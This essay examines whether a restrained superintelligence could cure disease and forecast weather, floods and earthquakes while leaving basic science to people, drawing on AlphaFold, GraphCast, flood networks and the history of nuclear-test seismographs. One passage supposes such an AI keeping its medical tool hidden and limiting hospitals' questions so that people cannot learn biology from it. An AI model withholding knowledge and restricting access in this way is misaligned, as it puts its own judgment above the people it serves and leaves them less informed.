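The biologists who use structures in other research have benefited more clearly. Hill and Stein looked at papers on what proteins do, leaving out those that report structures. After the release, research on proteins with no earlier structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. For example, a laboratory studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish knew of an essential protein on the egg but not how it recognized sperm. With AlphaFold's help, the team identified a group of three sperm proteins that the egg protein seemed to recognize, one of which had no known role in reproduction. This gave them a hypothesis to test, and they confirmed it by experiment.

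So far, AlphaFold has visibly done more for basic biology than for medicine, which people hoped it would transform. Hill and Stein found no increase in early laboratory tests of possible drugs against the newly predicted proteins, though their figures are noisy, cover only three years, and miss most of what companies do in private. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes a study, supported by Google DeepMind, that found only moderate and mixed effects on patents and on clinical and disease research.

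### Why curing every disease may need general tools

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks most diseases will be cured with this kind of tool. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for over half of all progress in biology. Most are general-purpose ways to measure or change living things, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and the gene-editing method CRISPR. They matter because biology is complicated and good data are scarce, and a new tool helps with both problems. Amodei expects powerful AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, enough to prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease and most cancer.

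If Amodei is right, the proposal to leave biology to people would be hard to carry out. A better microscope shows a healthy cell as clearly as a diseased one, and scientists found CRISPR by studying how bacteria fight off viruses. An AI that built such tools for medicine would have general-purpose knowledge and could hardly avoid producing more.

The argument applies much more strongly to curing all disease than to curing Alzheimer's. An AI might cure a particular disease by blind search, without any new tool. But there are thousands of diseases, many of them rare, and a separate search for each could be very slow, so general tools look more attractive as the list gets longer.

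Hassabis wants to cure all disease. Asked on *60 Minutes* in 2025 whether AI could end disease, he said it was within reach, perhaps within a decade or so, and added "I don't see why not." He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of AlphaFold. He has long wanted to build a virtual cell, a simulation accurate enough for scientists to try out experiments on, probably starting with yeast. A working virtual cell would be very useful for designing drugs. It would also let anyone answer many of the questions cell biologists now study.

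Drug design is the furthest along of these goals. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) reports on ESMFold2, an open-source model from the research institute Biohub. Its makers used it to design antibodies and other proteins that attach to targets in cancer and immune disease, and a high proportion worked in the laboratory. Earlier that year, Isomorphic Labs announced a model that is much better at predicting how proteins interact, but it has kept the model private. However, attaching to a target is only an early step towards a working drug.

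Biohub also used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures, mostly of proteins from microbes in soil, seawater and other environments. Few of these proteins have any obvious connection with disease, but once the model existed, it was natural to run it on them too.

Google DeepMind's genome model AlphaGenome, published in January 2026, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would affect the activity of nearby genes. Doctors could use it to look for the mutation behind a rare disease. The same predictions are useful for studying the function of the 98% of human DNA that doesn't code for proteins.

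Simulated cells are further behind. Researchers at the University of Illinois have simulated the whole life cycle of a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes, but they built the simulation from chemical reactions that people had already worked out. For human cells, most groups train neural networks to predict what happens when someone switches a gene off. In 2025 Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested several of these networks and found that none did better than very simple methods, such as adding the effects of two separate changes to predict their combined effect. A virtual human cell that doctors could rely on will probably need much better data, and collecting it would itself be a large programme of basic biology.

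Google has moved away from specialized tools. It has broken up the AlphaFold team, and KultureGeek's *Google DeepMind démantèle l’équipe AlphaFold pour accélérer sur Gemini* (2026) reports that several of the scientists now work on projects in genomics, enzyme design and nuclear fusion based on Gemini, Google's general AI model. A program that only predicts protein shapes would be fairly easy to reserve for medical use, but it's much harder to see how anyone would do that with a model that can work on both enzymes and fusion reactors.

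### Getting biology out of a trained model

If a restrained superintelligence built a specialized tool anyway and gave it only to hospitals, biologists could still learn from the tool's answers, as they did from rapamycin. They could also study the tool's internal workings to learn how it arrives at those answers.

A neural network is a very long list of unlabeled numbers, but researchers can see which ones change when the input changes, and can alter some of them to see how the output changes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that protein language models, which learn from hundreds of millions of sequences, come to contain information about protein structure and function. ESMFold, an earlier relative of ESMFold2, uses such a model to predict structures.

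AlQuraishi's team studied OpenFold during training. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* (2024) describes how separate training runs went through similar stages, in which the predicted proteins first resembled a line, then a flat sheet and finally a solid shape. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues studied how the trained ESMFold forms a hairpin, a common structure in which the chain doubles back on itself. They took internal values from the model's calculation for a protein with a hairpin, copied them into its calculation for a protein without one, and could make a hairpin appear in the prediction. The early layers mostly passed on chemical information, such as which amino acids carry a charge, and later layers computed distances. *Match and Correct* (2026) examines a computation that recurs across the layers of AlphaFold-type models.

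So far, researchers have learned more about the models than about proteins from this work. Given the tests by Masters and Feldman, we can't assume that a rule inside AlphaFold is a law of nature. Biologists would have to test the rule by experiment, as the zebrafish team did.

A medical model meant only to make a diagnosis has already led more directly to a publishable hypothesis. Prima Mente, a company, had trained the model on human DNA to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in a patient's blood. It then worked with Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, to find out what the model relied on. In January 2026 they reported that much of the signal came from the lengths of the fragments, which researchers had apparently not used to detect Alzheimer's before. They could then build a simpler test from the lengths alone. Fragment lengths depend partly on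 which cells the DNA came from and how those cells died, so the finding also gives biologists a clue about the disease. It still needs to be confirmed in more patients.

The superintelligence could prevent this by keeping the tool on its own computers and sending hospitals only the answers. Biologists would then have to learn by changing one thing at a time and watching how the answer changed, as Masters and colleagues did with CDK2. This is slower and reveals less than examining the tool itself, but with enough questions they could still learn a good deal. To stop them, the AI would have to limit how many questions a hospital could ask, which would be hard to explain to patients.

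## Weather and flood forecasts learned from data

The other task a restrained superintelligence would keep is forecasting disasters. People already forecast weather well, and since the 1950s they have done so by solving the equations of physics. In the past few years, neural networks that contain none of those equations have learned to forecast from records of past weather, usually more accurately. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without explaining how they fold. Perhaps an AI could likewise warn of storms and floods and leave climate physics and hydrology, the study of water on land, to people.

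### Two ways to forecast the weather

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, based on satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into boxes, uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. The equations of motion are a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which forecasters used for decades before AI produced proofs about them in 2026. Many thunderstorms are smaller than a box, so the program also needs approximate formulas for their overall effect.

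The leading model of this kind belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which is funded by 23 countries. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) point out in *GraphCast* that a huge archive of past weather does little to improve such a model directly. Experts have to find better formulas instead, which is slow and expensive.

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learns from the archive instead. It starts with two snapshots of the world's weather, one from now and one from six hours ago. Each has about a million points, about 28 km apart at the equator, with 227 values at each point, such as the temperature near the ground and the wind at 37 levels of the atmosphere. The first layer of the network condenses this data onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe. Every node is linked to its neighbours, and some are also linked to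 nodes thousands of kilometres away. In each of the next 16 layers, the nodes pass information along these links and update their values. The last layer turns the result into a predicted change at each of the original points.

Adding that change to the current snapshot gives the weather six hours ahead. The network then uses its prediction as the current weather and repeats the process. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one chip. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on weather from 1979 to 2017, adjusting its 36.7 million internal numbers to reduce the squared error, first for six-hour forecasts and eventually for three-day ones. On weather from later years, it beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

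GraphCast needed no new physics, but it relied on a lot of existing physics through its training data. Nobody measures the wind at a million points and 37 levels, so its training archive, ERA5, fills the gaps between real measurements with an older version of ECMWF's physical model. Most AI models also start each forecast from an estimate of today's weather that a physical model helped to produce, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), although the first models that work directly from observations are now appearing.

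If a storm might hit either of two cities, a model trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the two outcomes, which is a weak wind over both. GenCast, a later model from the same company, avoids this by producing many separate forecasts. Each starts from different random noise, which the model refines in several passes into one plausible state of the weather 12 hours ahead, given the two states before it. It then feeds that state back in, as GraphCast does. If 10 out of 50 forecasts bring a hurricane to Miami, the chance is about 20%. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023), in *GenCast*, report that the model makes a set of 15-day forecasts in 8 minutes, and that these were better than ECMWF's own set, or ensemble, on 97.4% of 1,320 measures.

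ECMWF began issuing official AI forecasts in 2025 from its own network, AIFS. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than the physical model's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, the improvement gives up to an extra day of warning. In May 2026 ECMWF released a second version, which also forecasts waves and snow cover, both better than the physical model does (ECMWF 2026).

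On the same day, ECMWF upgraded the physical model, improving its treatment of heavy rain and sea ice. ECMWF still needs that model to represent interactions between air, ocean and ice, and to provide fine detail, since it works at a resolution of 9 km and AIFS at 31 km. AIFS also needs some physical constraints built in. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues describe an earlier revision that added a layer to the network to rule out impossible results, such as negative rainfall.

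Tropical weather is perhaps the best evidence that forecasts can work without a theory. It is predictable several days ahead mostly because of how thunderstorms interact with very large waves in the atmosphere. *WP-MIP* (2026), a plan for comparing AI and physical models, calls the AI models' progress in the tropics impressive partly because they don't explicitly represent that interaction.

### Flood forecasts for rivers nobody measures

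Floods are harder to calculate from physics than weather is, because a river's flow depends on soil, rock and roots that nobody has mapped in enough detail. Hydrologists therefore tune their models to each river using a long record of its flow. But only a few percent of the world's watersheds, the areas of land that drain into a river, have a gauge to record that flow. The hydrologists' international association made predicting the flow of rivers without gauges its main problem from 2003 to 2012, and reported little progress at the end of the decade.

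*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that Google trained on data from 5,680 gauges around the world. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes weather data one day at a time and carries a set of numbers, its memory, from each day to the next. Learned rules determine how much of each number to keep and how much to add. Google's model processes the past 365 days of weather this way, then passes its memory to a second network, which takes in the coming week's weather forecast from ECMWF's physical model and predicts a range of likely flows for each day.

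Nearing and colleagues tested the network on rivers and years absent from its training data, and compared it with GloFAS, Europe's global flood forecasting system. They scored both from 0 to 1, where a system scores high only if it predicts most floods and gives few false alarms. For floods of a size that a river reaches about once in five years, the network's average score ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the southwest Pacific. GloFAS's ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. Both systems miss many floods or give many false alarms. But the network was about as reliable five days ahead as GloFAS was for the current day, even though GloFAS's developers had tuned it to some of the test rivers.

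The network's lead was smaller for rarer floods. For two-year floods, it did better than GloFAS at 70% of gauges. For ten-year floods, it did better at 49%, tied at about 27% and did worse at the rest.

Google publishes the forecasts free for more than 80 countries. The World Bank has estimated that bringing flood warnings in developing countries up to the standard in rich countries would save 23,000 lives a year. That is a strong reason for an AI that can forecast floods to do it. Nearing and colleagues think the best way to improve the forecasts is to collect and share more river data. Hydrologists would use the same data for basic research.

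### What is left for hydrologists

Three years earlier, several of the same researchers had argued in *What role does hydrological science play in the age of machine learning?* (Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) that hydrology lacks theories that apply at the scale of a whole watershed, but that the networks' success suggests such theories should exist. If every river behaved in its own way, training on other rivers wouldn't help with a new one. Since it does help, rivers must have something in common that hydrologists haven't put into words. The researchers also argued that large sets of river data contain significantly more information than hydrologists have turned into theory or models.

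That is a clear example of spillover from learning that an answer exists. A hydrologist who had given up on finding general laws of watersheds now has a reason to look for them, though the network provides no direct clues to what they are.

Nearing and colleagues also warned that forecasting could separate from science, because the people who predict floods would no longer need the people who explain them. They asked hydrologists to show where and when understanding physical processes improves a prediction. The separation they feared is roughly what the proposal to leave science to people requires. If forecasters don't need the theory, an AI can do the forecasting and leave the theory to people. The hydrologists worried that nobody might then pay for the theory, much as donors lost interest in polio.

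Other hydrologists mostly responded by looking for ways to work with the networks. *Broadening the use of machine learning in hydrology* (2021), an editorial in *Frontiers in Water*, agreed that better predictions had come from training on large amounts of data rather than from building in assumptions about physical processes, and encouraged hydrologists to use machine learning more widely. *Coevolution of machine learning and process based modelling to revolutionize Earth* (Razavi, 2022) favours developing machine-learning and process-based models together.

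There is a good argument for keeping physical models, whatever their scores. A city may want to know how much worse its floods will be if it paves over the farmland upstream. A physical model can represent the new concrete, but a network trained only on past records can't, unless those records include rivers that went through a similar change.

### Snow and sea ice inside the networks

A network may have to learn some hydrology to forecast floods at all. Snow that falls in January can flood a valley in April, so a network that predicts April's floods correctly must keep some record of the snow. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) looked for this kind of record in the memories of LSTMs trained on two watersheds, one with snow and one without, and found patterns consistent with what hydrologists know about how water collects and drains.

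*Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) made a more direct comparison in a simulated watershed. The network received no data on snow or soil water, but some numbers in its memory rose and fell with them. People wrote the simulation's equations, so the experiment could only reveal something they already knew.

Weather networks also contain recognizable physics. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) broke down the activity of GraphCast's middle layer into 4,096 patterns, only a few of which are active at any one place and time. One pattern follows hurricanes and typhoons around the world. It scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it identifies them, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. When MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened the pattern, GraphCast predicted a stronger hurricane, and the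 winds and pressures changed together much as physics requires. Two other patterns follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs. This is only a correlation, and the patterns may follow something else that changes with the seasons as sea ice does. Some patterns reflected the layout of the network's mesh rather than the weather.

Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, did a similar study of Microsoft's Aurora model. They could tell from the encoder whether a place was land or sea, whether its air was unstable and whether its temperature was extreme, but had less success with the rarest events.

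Researchers could in principle learn new physics from a forecasting network in this way. So far they have found quantities that already had names, partly because they search by comparing the network's numbers with known measurements. A pattern that corresponded to an unknown property of watersheds would be much harder to recognize.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

What a network has learned matters most when it faces new kinds of weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by training a weather network called FourCastNet without the strongest storms. A gray swan is a physically possible event that has not happened in the period on record. The researchers removed every snapshot in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the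 level of a Category 3 hurricane, which left out a quarter of the data. (Normal pressure is about 1,013 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger storm.) As a control, they trained other copies with a random quarter of the data removed but the strong storms left in.

They then had the networks forecast 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest class, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. The networks whose training data included strong storms did fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In the other networks' forecasts, storms stopped strengthening soon after they passed 988 hPa, and their pressure barely fell below 980. If a storm was already stronger than that when the forecast began, these networks predicted that it would weaken. In 2023 Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, but these networks forecast a moderate Category 3 storm. They forecast ordinary weather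 and the paths of storms as well as the others did, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

The reduced training data still contained storms from outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 hurricane's. These didn't help, because such storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while hurricanes get theirs from condensing water. But FourCastNet did learn something about how hurricanes work in one ocean that it could apply in another. Networks trained on strong hurricanes in the Atlantic, but none in the western Pacific, predicted that the Pacific storms would strengthen. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data.

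It hadn't learned one of their basic laws, however. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure on the air circling a hurricane roughly balances two outward effects:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f depends on the Earth's rotation. The first term on the right is the centrifugal force and the second is the Coriolis force. Real storms follow this equation closely, but FourCastNet's forecasts didn't within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. The fully trained version could therefore forecast a Category 5 hurricane fairly well while violating the equation that relates its winds to its pressure. Sun and colleagues conclude that the version trained without strong storms failed mainly because it lacked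 examples of them, and that enforcing the equation might not have fixed this.

### Has the gap closed?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that three leading AI models had a similar weakness with real weather. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a location went beyond anything seen there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this count, 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, with a single heatwave producing thousands. ECMWF's physical model forecast heat, cold and wind records better than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at almost every lead time, although most of these networks beat it on ordinary weather. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts could not go far past it.

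Wessel and colleagues replied in October that this comparison was unfair, because all three networks predict averages. Suppose a city's record is 39°C and the next afternoon is equally likely to reach 36°C or 40°C. The average is 38°C, so a network that predicts averages will forecast 38°C, below the record, however accurately it has learned the odds. A physical model simulates one possible afternoon, so it will sometimes forecast 40°C.

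For a fair comparison, Wessel and colleagues tested models that produce many forecasts, which together give probabilities. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. The table gives their results for record heat over land in 2022. The corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble uses a standard statistical adjustment based on its past errors. WeatherNext 2 is a newer Google model.

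| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF's, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical model | – | 39–45% |
| The same, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast (operational) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

On 19 July 2022, London got hotter than ECMWF had predicted in any of its 50 forecasts from 12 hours earlier, while the AI models gave the temperature it reached a reasonable chance.

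The result depends somewhat on which data the forecasts are judged against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own estimate of each day's weather, which the two AI models had been fitted to. That estimate had 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 had 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Judged against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and at some ranges the physical ensemble did better. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check, the AI models' Brier scores for records were 7 to 19% better. This is one year and one variable, but for heat the gap has probably closed. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing models that give probabilities too.

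For hurricanes, the gap has closed only in part. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's position better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN still underestimated the strongest winds, and the physical ensemble forecast them more accurately. Some of FGN's error may come from its training data, ERA5, which itself understates hurricane winds, so the error isn't necessarily a failure to extrapolate.

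A plausible reason the networks cope better with record heat is that most of these records are local. Forty degrees was new to London, but the global training data included many afternoons that hot in Spain, just as FourCastNet could use Atlantic hurricanes to forecast Pacific ones. The data contain no comparable example for a hurricane stronger than any on Earth since 1979.

### Forecasts for a warmer world

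Much of the weather in a warmer climate will still resemble weather that has already occurred somewhere, and forecasters can retrain their networks every year. Sun and colleagues mention a study in which AI models' short-range forecasts held up fairly well under climate change. So an AI could probably keep forecasting familiar hazards a week or two ahead from data and existing physics, without answering most of the open questions in climate science.

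Unprecedented events are the problem, and they can be the deadliest. One remedy is to train networks on artificial disasters. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the conditions from which Hurricane Fiona developed in 2022, choosing them by tracing how each would affect a weather model's forecast. The altered storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. But someone has to know whether such a storm could really occur. Sun and colleagues doubt that purely generative AI can produce realistic storms beyond its own training data, and they think physical models are a more promising source. If they are right, physical theory is still needed to make the training data, though not for the daily forecast.

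Zhang and colleagues want governments to keep funding physical models and run them alongside AI. As long as forecasters need physical models to supply training data and starting conditions and to predict the rarest storms, governments will have a practical reason to pay for research on clouds and oceans. Networks that learn directly from observations would weaken that reason.

Past data is less useful for forecasting the distant future. A city planning a sea wall needs to know how high the water will come in 2100, and no archive contains the weather of a planet three degrees warmer. (Past examples may also be of little help with large earthquakes, because they are so rare.) To forecast the sea level well, a superintelligence would need to know how clouds and ice sheets respond to warming, which are among the biggest open questions in climate physics. It could give the city a height for the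 wall without explaining its reasons. But if it told every port in the world to prepare for a rise of two metres, glaciologists would conclude that the Antarctic ice is less stable than most of them had thought.

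## Seismographs built to detect nuclear tests

Forecasters need instruments, and an instrument built to detect one thing usually records others. In the 1960s the United States paid for seismographs and satellites to detect secret nuclear tests. The seismographs also helped show that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, and the satellites recorded previously unknown flashes of gamma rays from distant galaxies. A superintelligence that warned people of earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and tsunamis would need many more instruments, and their data might settle basic questions even if the AI explained nothing.

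### A network for detecting bombs

In the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The American government didn't want to ban tests that it couldn't detect, and an underground explosion can look much like a small earthquake on a seismograph. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes seismology at the time as still fairly primitive, with a handful of dedicated workers and few resources. Tripathy-Lang and Bohon's *Global seismographic networks part I* reports that a presidential panel recommended raising spending on seismology from about $0.7 million a year to $18 million.

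One result was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. The Defense Department paid for it, and a civilian agency, the Coast and Geodetic Survey, installed the first station in 1961. *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, a 1977 National Academies report, counts 123 original stations. They were in about 60 countries, but not in China or the Soviet bloc.

Every station had the same six seismometers, three for fast vibrations and three for slow. Its crystal clock was accurate to one part in ten million, so it drifted by about four thousandths of a second between the radio time checks every 12 hours. Each record began and ended with a calibration pulse, which let seismologists work out exactly how that instrument responded. Researchers could therefore compare a tremor recorded in Bolivia with the same tremor recorded in Japan. The stations sent their records to a single centre,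 which copied them onto film and supplied them cheaply to anyone who asked. During the 1960s, both the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located and the precision of those locations rose by a factor of three to five.

### From earthquakes to moving plates

Most geologists had rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift because nobody could explain how continents might plough through the ocean floor. In the early 1960s Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed that the floor itself moves, forming at mid-ocean ridges and sinking at deep trenches. In *Seismology and the New Global Tectonics*, Isacks, Oliver and Sykes (1968) compared this idea with what seismologists knew about earthquakes.

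Seismologists began with a map showing that most earthquakes fall in narrow, continuous belts around large areas that have very few. You would expect this pattern if the Earth's surface consisted of a few rigid plates that grind against each other only at their edges. But the map doesn't show which way the plates are moving.

Seismologists work out the direction of a fault's slip from the pattern of first ground movements at different stations. When a fault slips, it pushes on the rock in some directions and pulls on it in others, so the ground first moves away from the earthquake at some stations and towards it at others. The method requires reliable stations on all sides. With records from the new network, inconsistencies in the results fell from about 20% to less than 1%, according to the National Academies report.

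This made it possible to test a surprising prediction. In places, the crest of an ocean ridge stops and starts again some distance to one side, and a long fault joins the two ends. Suppose a ridge runs from south to north, and its northern half lies further east. The obvious explanation is that the fault broke a straight ridge and carried the northern half east. If so, the rock on the north side of the fault should still move east in earthquakes.

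In 1965 the geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson proposed instead that new sea floor spreads outwards from the crest of each half of the ridge. Between the two crests, the rock north of the fault comes from the northern crest and moves west, while the rock south of it comes from the southern crest and moves east. So in an earthquake the north side should move *west*. Earthquakes on the fault should also happen only between the crests, because beyond them the sea floor on both sides moves the same way.

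Lynn Sykes examined 17 earthquakes along the ridges. Those on the connecting faults had all slipped in the direction Wilson predicted, and nearly all earthquakes on such faults occurred between the ridge crests. Isacks and colleagues called this a case in which data could give a yes-or-no answer, which is rare in the earth sciences.

At the trenches, earthquakes occur as deep as 700 km. Under Tonga they lie in a thin sheet that slopes down at about 45°. Jack Oliver and Bryan Isacks found that waves travelling up this sheet moved faster and lost less energy than waves elsewhere in the mantle, which suggested a slab of cold, stiff rock about 100 km thick. They concluded that the old sea floor was sinking there. A slab sinking at 45° and 10 cm a year would take about ten million years to reach a depth of 700 km, and a slab that thick could still be fairly cool by then.

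Xavier Le Pichon used magnetic patterns in the sea floor to calculate how six rigid plates should move. The slip directions of about a hundred earthquakes around the world closely matched his calculations.

The theory and the magnetic evidence did not come from the network, and much of the evidence for the sinking slab came from stations in Fiji and Tonga that Oliver and Isacks had set up for pure research. Isacks and colleagues admitted that they favoured the theory, although they had looked for seismological evidence against it and found no major obstacle. Richter (1969), in *Comments on paper by B. Isacks, J. Oliver, and L. R. Sykes*, praised the paper but had questions about Japan and the mountain belt that runs from the Alps into Asia. Even so, without the network, getting such a clear answer about the ridges would have taken much longer.

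The Pentagon bought the instruments, but Wilson made the prediction and Sykes tested it, so someone who wants scientific discoveries left to people would have little reason to object.

### Gamma-ray bursts

The Vela satellites, which the US Air Force first launched in October 1963, watched for nuclear tests in space and the atmosphere with detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. The designers knew that someone could hide a bomb's flash by exploding it behind the Moon, but that the radioactive debris would soon spread into view. They therefore built the gamma-ray detectors to record how the radiation changed over several seconds. *A brief history of the discovery of cosmic gamma-ray bursts* (Bonnell and Klebesadel, 1996) explains that this also let the detectors record how a burst from deep space changed over time.

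Ray Klebesadel, at Los Alamos, kept a file of signals that had triggered the detectors but clearly weren't bombs. In 1969 he and Roy Olson found one from 2 July 1967 with two peaks, about a hundred times as strong as the background. Eckhardt's *The Weapons-Test Connection* describes how hard such events were to pick out. Over 15 months, one Vela 4 satellite recorded 73 signals and its partner about 100, but only eight signals reached both satellites within ten seconds. Five of those matched solar flares.

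Later satellites had better clocks, so the team could work out roughly where a burst came from. If two satellites are a distance *d* apart and one detects the burst a time Δ*t* before the other, the source lies at an angle θ from the line between them, where

cos θ = *c*Δ*t*/*d*

and *c* is the speed of light. Satellites on opposite sides of the orbit were about 240,000 km apart, which light crosses in 0.8 seconds. A delay of 0.4 seconds therefore gives cos θ = 0.5, or an angle of 60°. That describes a circle on the sky, and a third satellite narrows it to two points. Klebesadel, Strong and Olson (1973), in *Observations of Gamma-Ray Bursts of Cosmic Origin*, reported 16 bursts and ruled out the Earth and the Sun as sources. Astronomers later traced such bursts to collapsing stars and merging neutron stars, most of them billions of light years away.

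Astronomy's *Searching for GRBs* repeats the common story that the results were classified until 1973. Bonnell and Klebesadel say that neither the data nor the discovery was classified, and that the team spent those years checking.

Nobody had predicted these bursts the way Wilson predicted the movement of the ridges. The physicist Stirling Colgate had asked in 1959 whether an exploding star might trigger the satellites, but searches around the dates of known supernovae found nothing. The discovery came from trying to rule out false alarms. Anyone who runs a warning system has to do this, and may learn something new about nature by doing it.

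### Earthquake forecasting in 2026

A prediction gives the time, place and size of a particular earthquake, while a forecast gives probabilities. Nobody can yet reliably predict a large earthquake. Early warning starts only once an earthquake has begun. Nearby seismometers detect the first waves, and an alert can reach more distant places before the strongest shaking does. The New Indian Express' *Seismic challenge for AI* (July 2026) says such alerts give people a few seconds to several tens of seconds of warning, which is long enough to stop a train.

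Seismologists are much better at forecasting aftershocks. The usual method is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake can trigger others. The expected rate of earthquakes at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ *K* · 10^(α(*M*ᵢ − *M*₀)) / (*t* − *t*ᵢ + *c*)^*p*

μ is the constant background rate, and the sum covers all past earthquakes, each with a magnitude *M*ᵢ and a time *t*ᵢ. *M*₀ is the smallest magnitude the model includes. The model contains almost no physics of faults, and seismologists fit the other constants, including the short time *c*, to past records. *p* is usually close to 1, so ten days after a large earthquake there are about a tenth as many aftershocks per day as there were after one day.

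Between 2007 and 2018, computers ran 27 such short-term models for California and stored more than 50,000 next-day forecasts. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, published in October 2026, compared those forecasts with 597 later earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. Environmental News Network's *New Forecasting Research Could Help Millions Living in Earthquake-prone Regions* calls the results the strongest evidence so far that models can reliably describe the next day's pattern of earthquakes. Earlier results from the same project, in Bayona's *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California*, were more mixed. Most models put earthquakes in the right places but forecast too many of them, especially in quiet periods. The 2026 comparison also counted earthquakes of about magnitude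 4, which rarely do much damage.

Machine learning has helped less with earthquake forecasting than with weather forecasting. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) compared neural networks with ETAS on Californian data and found that none of the networks did better.

The best-known trial of AI earthquake prediction took place in China, where a model from the University of Texas at Austin reportedly forecast about 70% of earthquakes a week ahead over seven months. The university's 2023 announcement listed 14 successes, one miss and eight false warnings, so more than a third of the warnings were wrong. A warning counted as a success if the earthquake struck within about 200 miles of the predicted place. A circle of that radius covers more area than Italy, which is too much to evacuate for a week.

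False alarms are a much bigger problem for the rare earthquakes that matter most. Suppose one strikes a city every 500 years, or 26,000 weeks, and an AI gives a false alarm in only 1% of weeks. The city would have 260 false alarms for every real earthquake.

### Can anyone predict a large earthquake?

A large earthquake may give no usable sign beforehand. On this view, it begins like any small one and grows only if the stress happens to be right along a long stretch of fault. To predict it, you would need to know the stress and friction in fine detail many kilometres underground. Alternatively, large earthquakes may have a preparatory phase, in which the fault starts to slip slowly or small earthquakes gather around it.

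In *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization of earthquake catalog features*, Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026) looked for a preparatory phase before five earthquakes. They grouped small earthquakes that were close together in space and time into families, then measured how tightly packed each family was, how fast it released energy, and its *b*-value. The *b*-value comes from the rule log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*, where *N* is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude *M*. With *b* = 1, there are ten times as many earthquakes above magnitude 3 as above magnitude 4. A lower *b*-value means a larger share are big, which may be a sign of high stress.

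An algorithm then sorted the families into categories without information on which ones came just before a large earthquake. An unusual category appeared before the earthquakes at L'Aquila in 2009, Iquique in 2014 and Kahramanmaraş in 2023, but not before those at Amatrice in 2016 or Noto in 2024. Earlier studies had reported unusual activity before the first three. Karimpouli and colleagues chose the data knowing where large earthquakes had happened, so the study doesn't measure how many false alarms the method would give in regions where no large earthquake followed. They describe prediction as unresolved, "if not impossible".

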